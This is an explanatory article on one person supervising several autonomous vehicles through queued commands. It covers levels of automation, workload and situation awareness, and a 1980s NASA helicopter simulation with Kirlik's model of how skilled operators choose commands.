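# Supervising Several Autonomous Vehicles Through Queued Commands

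## What a supervisor of several vehicles does

One person can direct several semi-autonomous vehicles at once by giving each a list of commands to carry out in order, instead of steering them by hand. Psychologists and engineers have studied this arrangement since the 1980s, first in laboratory simulations and later with drones, swarms and commercial fleets.

*The Organization of Perception and Action in Complex Control Skills* (Miller and Jagacinski, 1989) describes a simulation in which an operator controls four helicopters by giving each a list of commands, called an action string or command queue. To have a helicopter fetch cargo, the operator sets a cursor on a map and types Go To, then Load. A second line names home base and adds Unload; naming the base also tells the helicopter to fly there. The operator presses one button to start each line. While the helicopter flies to the point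 and picks up the cargo without help, the operator writes a list for the next one.

### From steering to supervising

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, by analogy with an office where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, give a strict definition and a looser one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop by measuring where something is, comparing that with where it should be, and correcting the difference. In the looser sense, the computer only has to turn a command into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary display,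 even if it gets no feedback as it acts.

In manual control, the person is part of the control loop. A pilot holding a helicopter over a spot must keep watching for drift and correcting it with the stick, and cannot look away for long. A supervisor works intermittently and relies more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. Supervision can be simple. Sheridan and Hennessy count an elevator operator who presses the "door open" button for a late passenger as a supervisor, because the operator overrides an automatic process.

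Once vehicles can steer themselves, one person can supervise several of them. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, depicted this arrangement as a single computer that interacts with the operator and sends instructions to many smaller computers, each in charge of a task.

The workshop report divides the supervisor's job into five functions. Planning means choosing goals and their order, which here includes deciding which cargo to fetch and with which helicopter. Instructing means putting the plan into a form the computer can execute, here the typed list. Monitoring means watching the list run and making small adjustments. Intervening means interrupting the automatic sequence to switch tasks or deal with an emergency. Learning means applying this experience to the next plan. For example, an operator who has seen a helicopter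 run short of fuel on a long trip will plan shorter trips.

These functions repeat at different rates. The operator makes adjustments often while monitoring, returns to instructing less often, after an intervention, and applies lessons to planning least often. With several vehicles the cycles overlap, and the operator may be planning for one while a second is halfway through its list and a third needs rescuing. Sheridan's own account adds the job of discovering when the machine has failed or finished. This is real work with four vehicles, though it may seem too obvious to list for one, because a vehicle that has reached the end of its list does nothing useful until somebody notices.

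An operator can leave more or less of the work to the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, set out the framework's ten levels of automation for decisions. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves (management by consent). At level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time (management by exception). At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and informs the operator afterwards, at level 8 only on request and at level 9 only if its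 own program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the operator.

Moving from management by consent to management by exception can matter a great deal. The Patriot missile system has both modes, and in the automatic mode operators have about 15 seconds to reject a launch. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report that problems in the automatic mode were the suspected cause of the shootdowns. They judge 15 seconds too short to tell false targets from real ones or friends from enemies.

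The ten levels concern decisions, but the framework of Parasuraman and his colleagues also separates a task into stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage. A queue of typed commands automates most of the acting and leaves nearly all of the deciding to the operator.

### What a queue changes

*Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, an early study by Brooks and Sheridan, tested whether people operate a remote manipulator arm better under supervisory control, in which a computer does the routine parts, than under manual control. The subjects did six jobs, including fetching a tool, removing a nut and sorting thirteen samples into two buckets. Supervisory control outperformed three of the four kinds of manual control tested. The fourth, a master arm that passed forces back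 to the operator's hand, was slightly faster but more prone to error. The groups were very small (three main subjects on four of the jobs and one on the other two, with Brooks as the experienced subject), so the ranking is more reliable than any exact ratio.

For several vehicles, the more useful part of that study is the way it divides up time. The time for a job is the sum of two parts:

task time = operator's time to set the job up + computer's time to carry it out

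A supervisor of several vehicles uses the second part to attend to the other vehicles, while an operator with one arm can do little during that time except watch.

A made-up example shows what the queue adds. Suppose a command takes five seconds to type and a minute to carry out, and a job needs four commands. The typing comes to 20 seconds whether the operator enters the commands singly or together. But an operator who enters them singly has to come back after the first minute, the second and the third, or else leave the vehicle standing. With a list, one visit buys about four minutes. So the saving lies in the returns and not in the typing, and returns are expensive: Chen and colleagues cite basic research in which people responded more slowly and made more mistakes just after switching tasks. The minutes gained help to determine fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle effectively.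 (A play, a named plan that the operator calls with a single command, can cut the typing as well.)

The drawback is that the operator must make decisions earlier. In the example, the operator chooses the fourth command at least three minutes before the vehicle reaches it, using the information available then. Miller and Jagacinski's simulation let people write lists well before they wanted them carried out, partly so that an experimenter could record their planning.

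Operators lack some information when they write the commands. In the simulation, a helicopter can carry 1,000 pounds, but the operator learns a piece of cargo's weight only when a helicopter loads it. An operator who writes Load for a helicopter that already has cargo aboard is therefore guessing that the total weight will be within the limit. The command also fails if the helicopter is above tree level or more than an eighth of a mile from the cargo. A warning then appears on the display, and the operator has to repair or abort the command list.

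Other lists go wrong because circumstances change while they run. The helicopter's automatic control keeps it on course to a particular spot but doesn't check whether there is still a reason to go there, so the operator must. The simulation therefore has buttons for changing a list in progress. Abort cancels the current goal, and Skip ends one action and moves to the next. Interrupt suspends the current line so that the operator can put a new one ahead of it, and keeps the unfinished actions for afterwards. All three depend on the operator noticing in time that something is wrong.

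*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports trials in which thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with occasional automation failures. Automating the implementation of decisions, the stage that a queue takes over, helped them most while the automation worked but made recovery worse when it failed. The task did not involve queuing commands for vehicles, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The mechanism plausibly does, since a person who has not been carrying out the actions has to find out the current state of the task before taking over.

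How much of the freed attention an operator can use depends on how much they trust the vehicles. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that people act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, regardless of how reliable it is. An operator who doubts that a helicopter will finish its list of commands spends the spare minutes checking on it, and at some point would do better to fly it by hand.

A longer list of queued commands gives the operator more time to spend elsewhere, but it also makes it more likely that a command will be out of date when the vehicle reaches it. The right length depends on how fast the situation changes and how well the operator can keep track of it.

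### Workload and its measures

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Hart and Staveland, whose 1988 rating scale for workload is the most widely used, defined it as the burden on an operator of reaching a given level of performance. On this view, workload depends on the person as much as on the task. Two operators may bring back the same cargo in the same time, one comfortably and the other at the limit of their capacity.

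The simplest way to find out is to ask. Hart and Staveland's scale, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, is, in NASA's description, a weighted average of ratings on six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The weights come from fifteen comparisons, one for each possible pair of subscales, in which the person picks the member of the pair that contributes more to workload. A subscale's weight *w* is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5. With *r* for the rating out of 100, the overall score is

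(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

If someone picks temporal demand in all five of its pairs and rates it at 80, that subscale adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to the total. Physical demand adds nothing if they never pick it, however high they rate it. Researchers sometimes skip the weighting to save time. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) compared the weighted and unweighted versions in an online study and found that the weighted version gave more insight at a reasonable burden on participants.

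Workload can also be measured through performance. An experimenter can count errors and delays on the main task, though a capable operator may hide a rising load by trying harder. A second task, such as answering messages while supervising, can reveal this load because the answers become slower or poorer as the vehicles take up more of the operator's capacity. But the second task also adds to the load. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Cummings in which instant messages drew people away from supervising simulated missiles and left them less aware of the situation when they came back.

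Physiological signs such as heart rate or brain activity can be measured without asking the operator questions or adding a task. Because the readings are continuous, designers of an experimental "cognitive cockpit" hoped to use them to raise and lower the level of automation according to the pilot's state. Cummings and colleagues thought the readings were too noisy, and varied too much between people, for operational use at the time.

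Measures of workload and performance can disagree, so a study that reports only one may mislead. In a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues, which the Army review summarises, people supervising simulated aircraft felt they had a lower workload under management by exception but performed worse, apparently because they settled for solutions that were merely good enough. In 2004 the same group found that perceived workload under management by exception rose as time pressure grew.

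Both too much and too little work harm an operator's performance. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, hundreds of alarms reached the operators in a very short time, and Cummings and colleagues describe how the operators settled on wrong explanations and disregarded evidence that did not fit. At the highest levels of automation, the operator only watches, and Chen and colleagues warn that this becomes a vigilance task, which leads to complacency and error.

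Cummings and colleagues describe performance as an arch-shaped curve, best at moderate workload and poor at either end. They adapted the curve from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 finding about arousal. The workload at which performance peaks depends on the task, the tempo and the operator's training and experience, among other things, so a designer cannot find it from the curve alone. Utilization, the share of a session spent actively dealing with tasks, roughly indicates where an operator is on the curve.

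Queues can leave an operator with too little to do or too much. There may be nothing to do while every list is running, and then two vehicles finish together as a third fails to load. The average workload over the session could look moderate even though the operator was hardly ever moderately busy.

### Situation awareness

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception (knowing what is happening), comprehension (knowing what it means) and projection (knowing what is likely to happen next). For the operator of a queue, perception is seeing that a helicopter has stopped, comprehension is realising that it stopped because its cargo is too heavy, and projection is foreseeing that the other helicopters will run out of commands while the operator deals with this one.

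Situation awareness is harder to measure than workload. One technique is to question the operator during the simulation, but the questions may disrupt the work, and operators who expect them may behave differently. Self-ratings avoid that problem, though Cummings and colleagues regard them as better evidence of how people judge themselves than of what they know.

Even the first level breaks down easily when a supervisor's attention moves between vehicles. In a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, described in the Army review, people watched video from one aircraft and one ground vehicle while the icons of targets they had already found changed position on a map. They missed most of these changes, especially when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment.

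Pilots also often fail to notice when a plan has become outdated. In a 2002 study by Muthard and Wickens, cited by Chen and colleagues, pilots detected only about 30 percent of the changes that should have led them to revise their flight plans, even though each pilot had only one aircraft and one plan to watch. Endsley's work suggests that operators who do detect a change may still struggle to understand how it affects the plan already under way.

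## The 1980s experiment with typed lists of commands

The helicopter simulation came from a project that Ohio State University did for NASA in the 1980s. Miller, an engineer, and Jagacinski, a psychologist, signed the final report, but it is essentially the doctoral dissertation of Alex Kirlik, who was also the most skilled operator in the project's experiments. In an early conference paper, *Investigation of crew performance in a multi-vehicle supervisory control task*, Miller, Plamondon and colleagues (1986) described the task as loosely based on the mission of a future generation of helicopters. They wanted to know how people simplify a problem when time is short and workload is high, and how someone working alone compensates for the lack of a partner.

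The operator notionally sits in a fifth helicopter, the scout, and sends typed commands to the other four. The operator flies the scout with joysticks or leaves it to an autopilot. If the operator looks away from the joysticks, the scout coasts to a stop and holds its altitude. A person working alone therefore steers one vehicle and supervises four, and the scores reflect both jobs.

### The world and the screens

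The simulated world is a square ten miles on a side, with open ground, light forest and heavy forest. It contains twelve pieces of cargo and eighteen enemies: six helicopters, six tanks and six fixed emplacements. The instructions for subjects gave only minimum numbers, so an operator could not be sure how much was left to find. The operator earns points by bringing cargo to home base and destroying enemies. A session lasts 30 minutes, or less if the operator loses the scout.

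Cargo and enemies appear on the map only when they come within range of a helicopter's sensor. The scout's sensor reaches 1.5 miles when it is above the trees and 0.4 miles when it is below them. The other four helicopters' sensors reach only 0.4 miles at any height. At the top speed of 80 miles an hour, the scout can therefore search about four square miles of new ground a minute from above the trees, and each of the others can search about one. Much of the difference between good and poor crews depended on whether they used the scout's ability to search faster.

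Every helicopter starts with a full tank and five missiles, and has to return home for fuel at least once, during the middle ten minutes. The missiles weigh 100 pounds each and count towards the 1,000-pound limit, so a helicopter that has not yet fired can lift only 500 pounds of cargo. Fuel burns faster with speed, weight and damage, up to eight times as fast in the worst combination.

Enemies put the operator under time pressure. An enemy within range can lock its radar onto a helicopter and start firing about 14 seconds later. Each hit has a 60 percent chance of destroying the helicopter. A helicopter has some cover in the forest but travels faster above the trees, where it has none.

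The map fills the central screen and shows the terrain, home base, the five helicopters and whatever they have discovered. It updates the moving objects once a second. A second screen has three parts. The bottom part shows the view from the scout's cockpit, which can contain thirty trees in heavy forest. The middle part shows warnings, the time left, the points so far, and the scout's fuel, altitude, missiles and spare lifting capacity. The top part shows the first four lines of each helicopter's command list.

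To see another helicopter's fuel and missiles, the operator presses the button for that helicopter and then Status. Its figures replace the scout's for about ten seconds.

### Writing a list

The operator opens the text editor by pressing one of the buttons F1 to F4, which stand for the four helicopters, and then Text. Every line has the same form:

goal:action,action,action

The goal is an enemy (E, then a letter for its colour and a number), a piece of cargo (C and a number), a search (S) or home base (X). Each action is entered with a single key. A helicopter's list can hold nine lines of up to 18 characters each.

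| Key | Action | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| G | Go To | The helicopter flies in a straight line to wherever the map's crosshairs were when the operator pressed G |
| ^ | Up | Rises above the trees |
| v | Down | Descends below the trees |
| L | Load | Works only if the helicopter is down, within an eighth of a mile of the cargo and within its weight limit |
| U | Unload | At home base this also refuels, rearms and repairs; elsewhere it leaves the cargo for another helicopter and earns nothing |
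| A | Attack | Rises, fires one missile and descends; the enemy must be within 0.4 miles |
| P | Patrol | Flies in a circle until the operator ends it |
| H | Hover | Holds position until the operator ends it |
| J | Jettison | Drops one missile to save weight |

The goal named in a line affects how the helicopter responds to enemy radar. When an enemy's radar locks onto a helicopter, the helicopter suspends its list and flees, unless its current line names that enemy as the goal. The designers presumably automated the escape because fourteen seconds is not long for an operator who is typing a list for something else.

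The subjects' instructions include a worked example, in which helicopter F1 attacks red enemy number 6, an enemy helicopter:

ER6:G,G,A

The operator presses F1 and Text, then types the goal. Next, the operator moves the crosshairs to a point on the way, presses G, moves them to a point near the enemy, presses G again, and adds A. Two black 1s on the map mark the points. Verify checks the line for mistakes such as a missing comma, and Exit closes the editor and adds the line to F1's list. F1 does not move until the operator presses F1 and Enable. It then flies to both points and stops, because every attack needs another press of Enable.

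From start to finish, this takes 17 presses and two placements of the crosshairs.

### Changing a list

The two Go To points are fixed, but red enemy 6 can fly as fast as F1 and may move away while F1 is on its way. Once the enemy is out of range of every sensor, the map shows an estimated position, extrapolated from its last heading, for 30 seconds before removing it. If the enemy is more than 0.4 miles away when F1 reaches the second point, a missile will miss and can destroy a friendly helicopter within range.

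So the operator presses F1 and Interrupt instead of Enable. The editor opens with a blank line at the top, and the rest of the old line, ER6:A, moves down to second place. If the map still shows the enemy, the operator sets the crosshairs on its new position, types ER6:G,A and presses Exit. A line entered this way starts at once, so F1 flies to the new point and again waits for permission to fire.

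The operator has to name red enemy 6 a second time because S:G,A, though quicker to type, would make F1 turn and run as soon as the enemy locked onto it. If the shot hits, the operator aborts the leftover ER6:A. If it misses, the operator can enable that line as a second attack.

After the operator presses Abort, the helicopter doesn't start its next line until the operator presses Enable. If the operator presses Skip just after an action has finished, the helicopter skips the next one. For example, an operator who tries to cut short a Go To just after the helicopter has arrived will instead skip the command after it.

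Enable also limits how much an operator gains by writing ahead. The actions within a line mostly run unattended, but a helicopter stops at the end of each line and waits for Enable, even if the next line is already on its list. An operator who writes three lines in advance still has to come back twice to press the button. The pause is a form of management by consent. It makes sense before an attack but is harder to justify before a flight home with cargo, though even then it gives the operator a chance to reconsider.

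### Three experiments

Brian Plamondon and Lynn Lytton ran the first two experiments, which differed only in the size of the crew. One used five single operators, and the other used five pairs. In each pair, a navigator typed commands for the four helicopters and a pilot flew the scout. The pilot had a duplicate set of buttons for the four helicopters but rarely touched them.

Each crew did twenty sessions, about ten hours in all. The experimenters rotated among four forests and four placements of cargo and enemies so that nobody could learn where things were. They also varied the scoring. In some sessions a piece of cargo earned 400 points and an enemy helicopter 100, and in others the values were reversed. In both, a crew lost 400 points for losing a helicopter and 100 for running one out of fuel. The maximum score was 6,000.

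The single operators averaged 758 points and the pairs 2,514, about three times as many. But Miller and Jagacinski also report that one of the five single operators scored higher than the average pair. If that operator's score is an average over the same sessions, the other four averaged under 320 points each, which is less than the value of one piece of cargo in a session that favoured cargo. The mean of 758 is therefore not typical of the single operators, since most of them barely broke even after subtracting their losses and one did very well.

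Because people differed so much, Kirlik stopped averaging and studied individual crews. He also suspected that twenty sessions had not been enough for everyone to reach their best. In a third experiment he trained two more people over more sessions, acting as the expert and advising them while they worked. He left out their results, leaving only his own, because some interaction with him continued even in the final sessions, when he was no longer supposed to give advice.

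The detailed comparison covers three crews: the best single operator from the early experiments (the "solo novice"), the best pair, and Kirlik himself. For each crew, he took the last eight sessions, dropped the worst and compared the remaining seven with *t*-tests. These tests can show that one crew's sessions differed reliably from another's, but not that pairs in general differ from single operators, because the comparison includes only one pair. There was no highly practised pair, so nobody knows what a second person would have added to an operator with Kirlik's experience.

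Kirlik, Plamondon and colleagues (1993) later described the task and the crews in a journal article, *Supervisory control in a dynamic and uncertain environment*. A companion paper by Kirlik, Miller and Jagacinski (1993) presented a computer model that could mimic the crews' behaviour.

### How the three crews worked

The expert and the pair did not differ significantly in points, and both scored higher than the solo novice. Kirlik, the expert, both flew the scout by hand and typed commands for the other four vehicles, while the pair split these two jobs.

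| | Solo novice | Best pair | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands typed per session | 44.7 | 67.4 | 51.7 |
| Average gap between commands | 40 seconds | 27 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Control of the scout | Autopilot | By hand | By hand |
| Cargo that the other four helicopters found | About 4.4 | About 4.4 | About 4.4 |
| Cargo that the other four helicopters unloaded | 4.3 | About twice as many | About twice as many |

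Miller and Jagacinski round the commands to 50 a session and conclude that an operator made a decision about the four helicopters every 36 seconds on average. The figure gives a fair idea of the pace, but one decision could take several commands. ER6:G,G,A, for example, is three commands and arguably one decision. If operators often typed strings like that, they made fewer decisions, further apart, with bursts of typing in between. On the other hand, the count omits the operator's decisions about the scout.

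The solo novice typed the fewest commands, even though he could use the autopilot to free his hands. The autopilot's drawbacks outweighed that benefit. It flew the scout at 60 miles an hour instead of the full 80, so the scout uncovered about three square miles a minute instead of four. It also burned fuel twice as fast, and any extra trips to refuel would reduce the area covered further. It could not accept a first destination until the scout had almost stopped, and sometimes it failed to find a way through the trees and cancelled the rest of its route.

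He also used the scout to carry cargo, and it unloaded about as much per trip home as each of his other helicopters. The pair and the expert kept their scouts searching and sent the other helicopters to collect what the scouts found. Their scouts unloaded 0.4 pieces of cargo per trip, and their other helicopters unloaded 1.6. This accounts for the last two rows of the table. In all three crews, the four other helicopters found about the same amount of cargo themselves, but only the pair and the expert also had them collect cargo the scout had found.

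Kirlik attributed the solo novice's low score mainly to this weak searching. The novice controlled the four helicopters effectively enough, but they had less to do. Working in a smaller part of the world may also have been his way of keeping the task manageable, the kind of simplification the project had set out to find.

Kirlik measured idleness as the share of the session that a helicopter spent stationary, which slightly overstates it because a helicopter also stands still to load. The pair kept the scout moving the most, as one would expect with a full-time pilot. More surprisingly, the expert kept the other four helicopters moving more than the pair did, even though the pair had a full-time navigator. He did this with about a quarter fewer commands, so each command must have kept a helicopter moving for longer on average.

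His scout stood still more than the pair's but searched more of the world, which suggests that he chose better routes. He also brought home 93 percent of the cargo he discovered, while the pair brought home 80 percent. The crews did not differ in when they found their cargo, so earlier discovery does not explain the gap. Kirlik thought the reason might be closer coordination between the scout and the carriers.

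The expert also asked for far less status information than the others. Each request takes two presses, some reading time and a moment to return to the previous task, and any helicopter with nothing to do stands idle during that time. Kirlik suggested that the expert decided faster because he could do without these checks. The idleness figures fit that explanation, but with only one expert this is a correlation, and his better routes or longer practice could have produced the same result. The checks were also partly redundant, because warnings appeared automatically when a helicopter fell below a quarter of a tank or a load was too heavy. Despite checking less, he lost no more helicopters to enemies than the other crews did.

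While watching the trainees, he could tell them what to do next as easily as if he were at the controls himself, but he struggled to explain why, and found it even harder to write down a general strategy. He reported that the task seemed foreign when he was away from the screen.

### The operator who never queued

The solo novice never queued command scripts for his helicopters. The designers had let people write lists in advance partly to make planning visible, so the lack of queued scripts could mean that he didn't plan and only reacted to whatever had just happened. Kirlik raised this possibility but said it was particularly hard to test, because the man might have planned his next scripts and kept them in his head until a helicopter needed them.

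Operators who queued a script had decided on those commands by the time they typed them, but an operator with an empty queue may also have had a plan and not yet typed it. Operators had good reasons to wait in this simulation. They had to come back to press Enable at the end of each line anyway, and could type the next line on the same visit. By then they would also know more, such as whether the last cargo had left room for another or where an enemy had gone. The drawback of waiting was that the helicopter stood still while they typed.

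That loss should leave helicopters idle, and the solo novice's helicopters did stand idle more than the expert's. The pair's helicopters also did, however, so idleness does not identify the operator who failed to plan. A more direct test would have been to pause the simulation occasionally and ask the operator what each helicopter was going to do next. An operator with a plan could have answered at once, though the questions themselves might have prompted some planning.

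### One interface throughout

The project cannot show whether a different way of entering commands would have helped the four struggling single operators. Plamondon's and Lytton's experiments differed only in crew size, and the whole team's 1987 conference paper compared one-person crews with two-person crews. The third experiment added practice and coaching. The project therefore had no second interface to compare with the first for its effect on workload or on how soon people become fluent.

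The crew comparison also did not measure workload directly. Kirlik treated idle helicopters as a sign that an operator could not cope with all the demands at once. But idleness measures performance, and an operator can maintain performance under a high workload by working harder. The expert's helicopters were seldom idle, but that does not show that he found the work easy.

Kirlik did not study learning and analysed only final sessions. His own results show that one person can fly a scout and command four helicopters quickly and well, but not how many hours that took or whether most people would reach that level. It is also hard to generalise from him because he was one of the researchers, had trained others on the task and presumably knew how the simulation worked. With more practice, the solo novice might have reached the expert's level, or he might have kept using the autopilot and carrying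 cargo in the scout, and become quicker at a mediocre strategy.

The helicopters' engines, sensors and radio links also never failed by themselves. Enemies could damage the helicopters and a badly written list could fail, but the operators never had to diagnose a fault. Using the scout to search and the others to carry would probably still help if the equipment were unreliable. The expert's habit of deciding without checking each helicopter's status is less safe to copy, because it worked in an experiment where fuel followed fixed rules and the low-fuel warning always came on.

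## How skilled operators choose commands, and what displays can do

Kirlik commanded his four helicopters quickly and well while rarely checking their status, but he could not explain how he chose his commands. To work out how an operator could do this, he wrote a computer program that played the same simulation with similar information and controls. Miller and Jagacinski's final report describes the program, which models an operator who makes most decisions by looking at the map.

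The model relies on the concept of affordance, which Kirlik took from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is an opportunity for action that a situation offers to a particular person or vehicle. A chair, for example, affords sitting. In the simulation, how strongly a piece of cargo affords loading depends on both the cargo and the helicopter. It affords loading to an empty helicopter nearby, less so to one several miles away, and not at all to one with no spare lifting capacity.

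Thinking in terms of affordances also simplifies the map. Enemy tanks are orange and enemy helicopters are red, but the same command attacks either, so the model treats them as one kind. Fixed emplacements count as a separate kind because the operator has to send a helicopter to them before the helicopter can fire.

### Scoring the possible actions

The perceptual part of the model consists of a dozen mechanisms, each of which gives a score to one kind of opportunity or danger. For loading a piece of cargo, the score is

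score = (1 − *d*/7) × *H* × *M* × *W* × *S*

where *d* is the distance in miles from the helicopter to the cargo. At seven miles or more the score is zero. Each of the other terms is either 1 or 0. *H* is 1 if the helicopter can fetch the cargo and get it home before the fuel or the session runs out. *M* is 1 if the helicopter has at least two missiles, *W* is 1 if it can lift the weight, and *S* is 1 if there is no fixed enemy within 0.4 miles of the cargo. A helicopter that is 2.1 miles away and meets all four conditions scores 0.7. If it has only one missile left, it scores zero however close it is.

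For the scout, the model also multiplies this score by a factor of 1 for the solo novice, 0.67 for the pair and 0.33 for the expert. A scout 2.1 miles from a piece of cargo scores 0.7 in the novice's model and about 0.23 in the expert's, where another helicopter will usually score higher. The novice's higher factor represents the habit of carrying cargo in the scout.

The scores for other actions are on the same scale. Attacking a fixed enemy scores at most 0.85, because it usually earned less than a piece of cargo. Flying home scores 1 if the helicopter has no more than one missile left. When a mobile enemy locks its radar onto a helicopter, attacking that enemy scores 1.01, slightly more than any other action.

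To decide where to search, the model scores every point on the map. For the scout, it adds two scores. One rises with the amount of forest the scout's sensor would cover from that point, and the other rises with how easily the scout can fly there, which favours open ground. The sum is high along the edges of forests, where the expert and the pair tended to fly. Kirlik chose the values to reproduce that habit. The model then picks about ten peaks in the score and compares routes only among those, which is far less work than comparing routes across the whole map. The crews needed some shortcut, since they often announced a route within a few seconds of first seeing the map.

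The other four helicopters mostly fly above the trees, so their scores leave out ease of travel. The model adds up the search value of the ground along the straight line to each point and adds a bonus if the helicopter would be near the scout. It then multiplies the total by 0 if the helicopter might collide with another on the way, or if it lacks the fuel to reach the point and then return home. The points within fuel range form an ellipse with the helicopter at one focus and home base at the other.

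A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of the adding and multiplying. It combines ease of travel, collision and fuel range in one sum, although no vehicle's search score in the model uses all three.

| | Waypoint A | Waypoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Search value | 8 | 5 |
| Ease of travel | −2 | −1 |
| Free of collisions (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 |
| Within fuel range (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 |
| Score | (8 − 2) × 1 × 0 = 0 | (5 − 1) × 1 × 1 = 4 |

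The operator sends the helicopter to B. Waypoint A is the better place to search, even allowing for the harder journey, but the helicopter would run out of fuel, so A's score is multiplied by zero. A high search value can offset a hard journey because the two are added together, but it can't raise a score that is multiplied by zero. If the helicopter refuels, A comes within range, its score becomes 6, and the operator chooses A instead.

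### One rule for deciding, coordinating and planning

Once every action has a score, each vehicle takes the action with the highest score, as long as no two vehicles go for the same object. Kirlik compared this to a manager who wants the best person for each job and the best job for each person. If the best person for a job has something more important to do, the manager gives the job to the next best person.

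In another made-up case, cargo appears close to home base. Helicopter F1 is 1.4 miles from it and F2 is 2.8 miles from it, so F1 scores 0.8 for loading it and F2 scores 0.6. But F1 is low on fuel and scores 0.9 for going home. F1 therefore goes home, the model sets F1's score for the cargo to zero, and F2 loads the cargo.

That decision uses current scores. To plan, the model applies the same rule to predicted scores. It predicts each vehicle's position, fuel and missiles at the end of its current action, then scores the possible actions again from there. In the example, F1 will soon be at home base with a full tank, 0.35 miles from the cargo, and from there it will score 0.95. This is higher than F2's 0.6, so the model leaves the cargo for F1 to collect after refuelling, and F2 carries on searching. Kirlik, Miller and Jagacinski called the prediction an "image" in their 1989 conference paper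 on the model, *Process model of skilled human performance in a dynamic uncertain environment*. Kirlik assumed that people make this prediction by picturing the map as it will be.

This rule also covers coordination, because the model treats the other vehicles as part of each vehicle's surroundings. The score for a search point can therefore depend on where the scout is heading. The versions for the expert and the pair, but not the novice, included a bonus for searching near the scout, which kept a helicopter close enough to collect what the scout found.

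However, the model can coordinate vehicles only in the present. It predicts each vehicle's future separately, so it cannot plan for two of them to meet later. Kirlik assumed that operators also picture one vehicle's future at a time, but he had no evidence for this. He noted that skilled chess players may be able to imagine several pieces moving.

Kirlik also tested how far ahead the model had to plan. The standard version chose up to three actions for each vehicle. An action, such as "load cargo 3", may take a whole line of typed commands. Planning further ahead added little. When he limited the expert's version to one action per vehicle, it brought home only 61 percent of the cargo it found, whereas every crew averaged at least 80 percent. The limited version often gave a job to a distant helicopter because a nearer one was momentarily busy.

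This result bears on whether the solo novice, who never queued a script, planned at all. The shortened model scored about as many points as he did, but it found plenty of cargo and left much of it behind, while he found little and brought most of it home. Kirlik took this difference as a reason not to attribute the novice's low score to short planning. But the difference is weak evidence that the novice planned ahead, because an operator who has found only a few pieces of cargo can bring most of them home without much planning.

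### From a choice to keystrokes

The last part of the model carries out the choice through a hierarchy of routines. The top routine compares what each vehicle is doing with what it should be doing and handles the highest-scoring change first. If that change is to load cargo, the top routine calls the cargo routine, which calls others to move the cursor, open the editor and type C3:^,G,v,L (rise, go to the cargo, descend, load). The higher routines do not need to track individual keys.

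Each keystroke and cursor movement takes time, and Kirlik estimated how much from videotapes. The novice took 1.5 seconds to press a button and the expert 0.75, mainly because the novice needed longer to find the right one. Typing most commands took the novice nine seconds, the pair five and the expert four. For the cursor, Kirlik used Fitts' law, under which a movement takes longer the further away and the smaller the target is:

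time = *a* + *b* × log₂(2 × distance / width)

The novice's values were *a* = 2 seconds and *b* = 0.33, and the expert's were *a* = 1 second and *b* = 0.15. To reach a piece of cargo 5 pixels wide from 160 pixels away, the novice would need about four seconds and the expert about two. These delays add up when an operator has four helicopters to command.

### How closely the model matched the crews

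Kirlik fitted the model to the solo novice, the best pair and himself by adjusting about twenty settings. He then compared each crew with its version of the model on 22 measures, such as points scored, cargo found by the scout and time spent idle. He found statistically significant differences in eight of the 66 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about three if the measures were independent.

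A model can pass such a test because its results vary a lot from session to session. Kirlik therefore also checked whether the three versions differed from one another in the same ways as the three crews, and they did in 54 of 66 comparisons. This is better evidence, but he had adjusted the settings using the same sessions he tested them on. The fit therefore shows that the model can reproduce how these crews behaved, but doesn't show that it could predict how a fourth crew would behave.

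The model of the expert, Kirlik, did not reproduce his late searches of the forest. In four of his seven sessions, he flew the scout straight into the forest in the last few minutes, presumably because there was nowhere else left to search. The model kept avoiding the forest because its values for forest and open ground were fixed, so its scout searched 54 percent of the world, compared with 65 percent for his. An enhanced model could recalculate the map as it went along, but a single map took about five minutes of computer time.

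The version of the model for the pair kept its helicopters too busy, leaving them idle for 18 percent of the session, compared with 25 percent for the real pair. When Kirlik slowed the model down to correct this, it lost too many helicopters to enemies. The model updated all its scores at the same rate, but he suspected that people notice an attack, which set off an alarm, faster than they notice cargo. The version for the novice stuck more rigidly than the novice did to taking cargo home one piece at a time.

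All three versions also got the time above the trees wrong, by about 13 percent, because Kirlik could find no consistent rule for when the crews used Up. The model's helicopters collided with one another so often that he had to reduce the distance that counted as a collision, a change none of the crews needed in the sessions he analysed.

In the model, the expert matches the pair largely because he flies, types and reads the map a little faster than they do. The reading times are less certain than the others because Kirlik could not observe them. He chose values that made the model fit: half a second for the expert, one second for the pair and three for the novice. Without such a delay, the model of the novice kept its helicopters far busier than the real novice did. Explaining the novice's idle helicopters by his slow map reading would therefore be circular.

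### Two accounts of fluent performance

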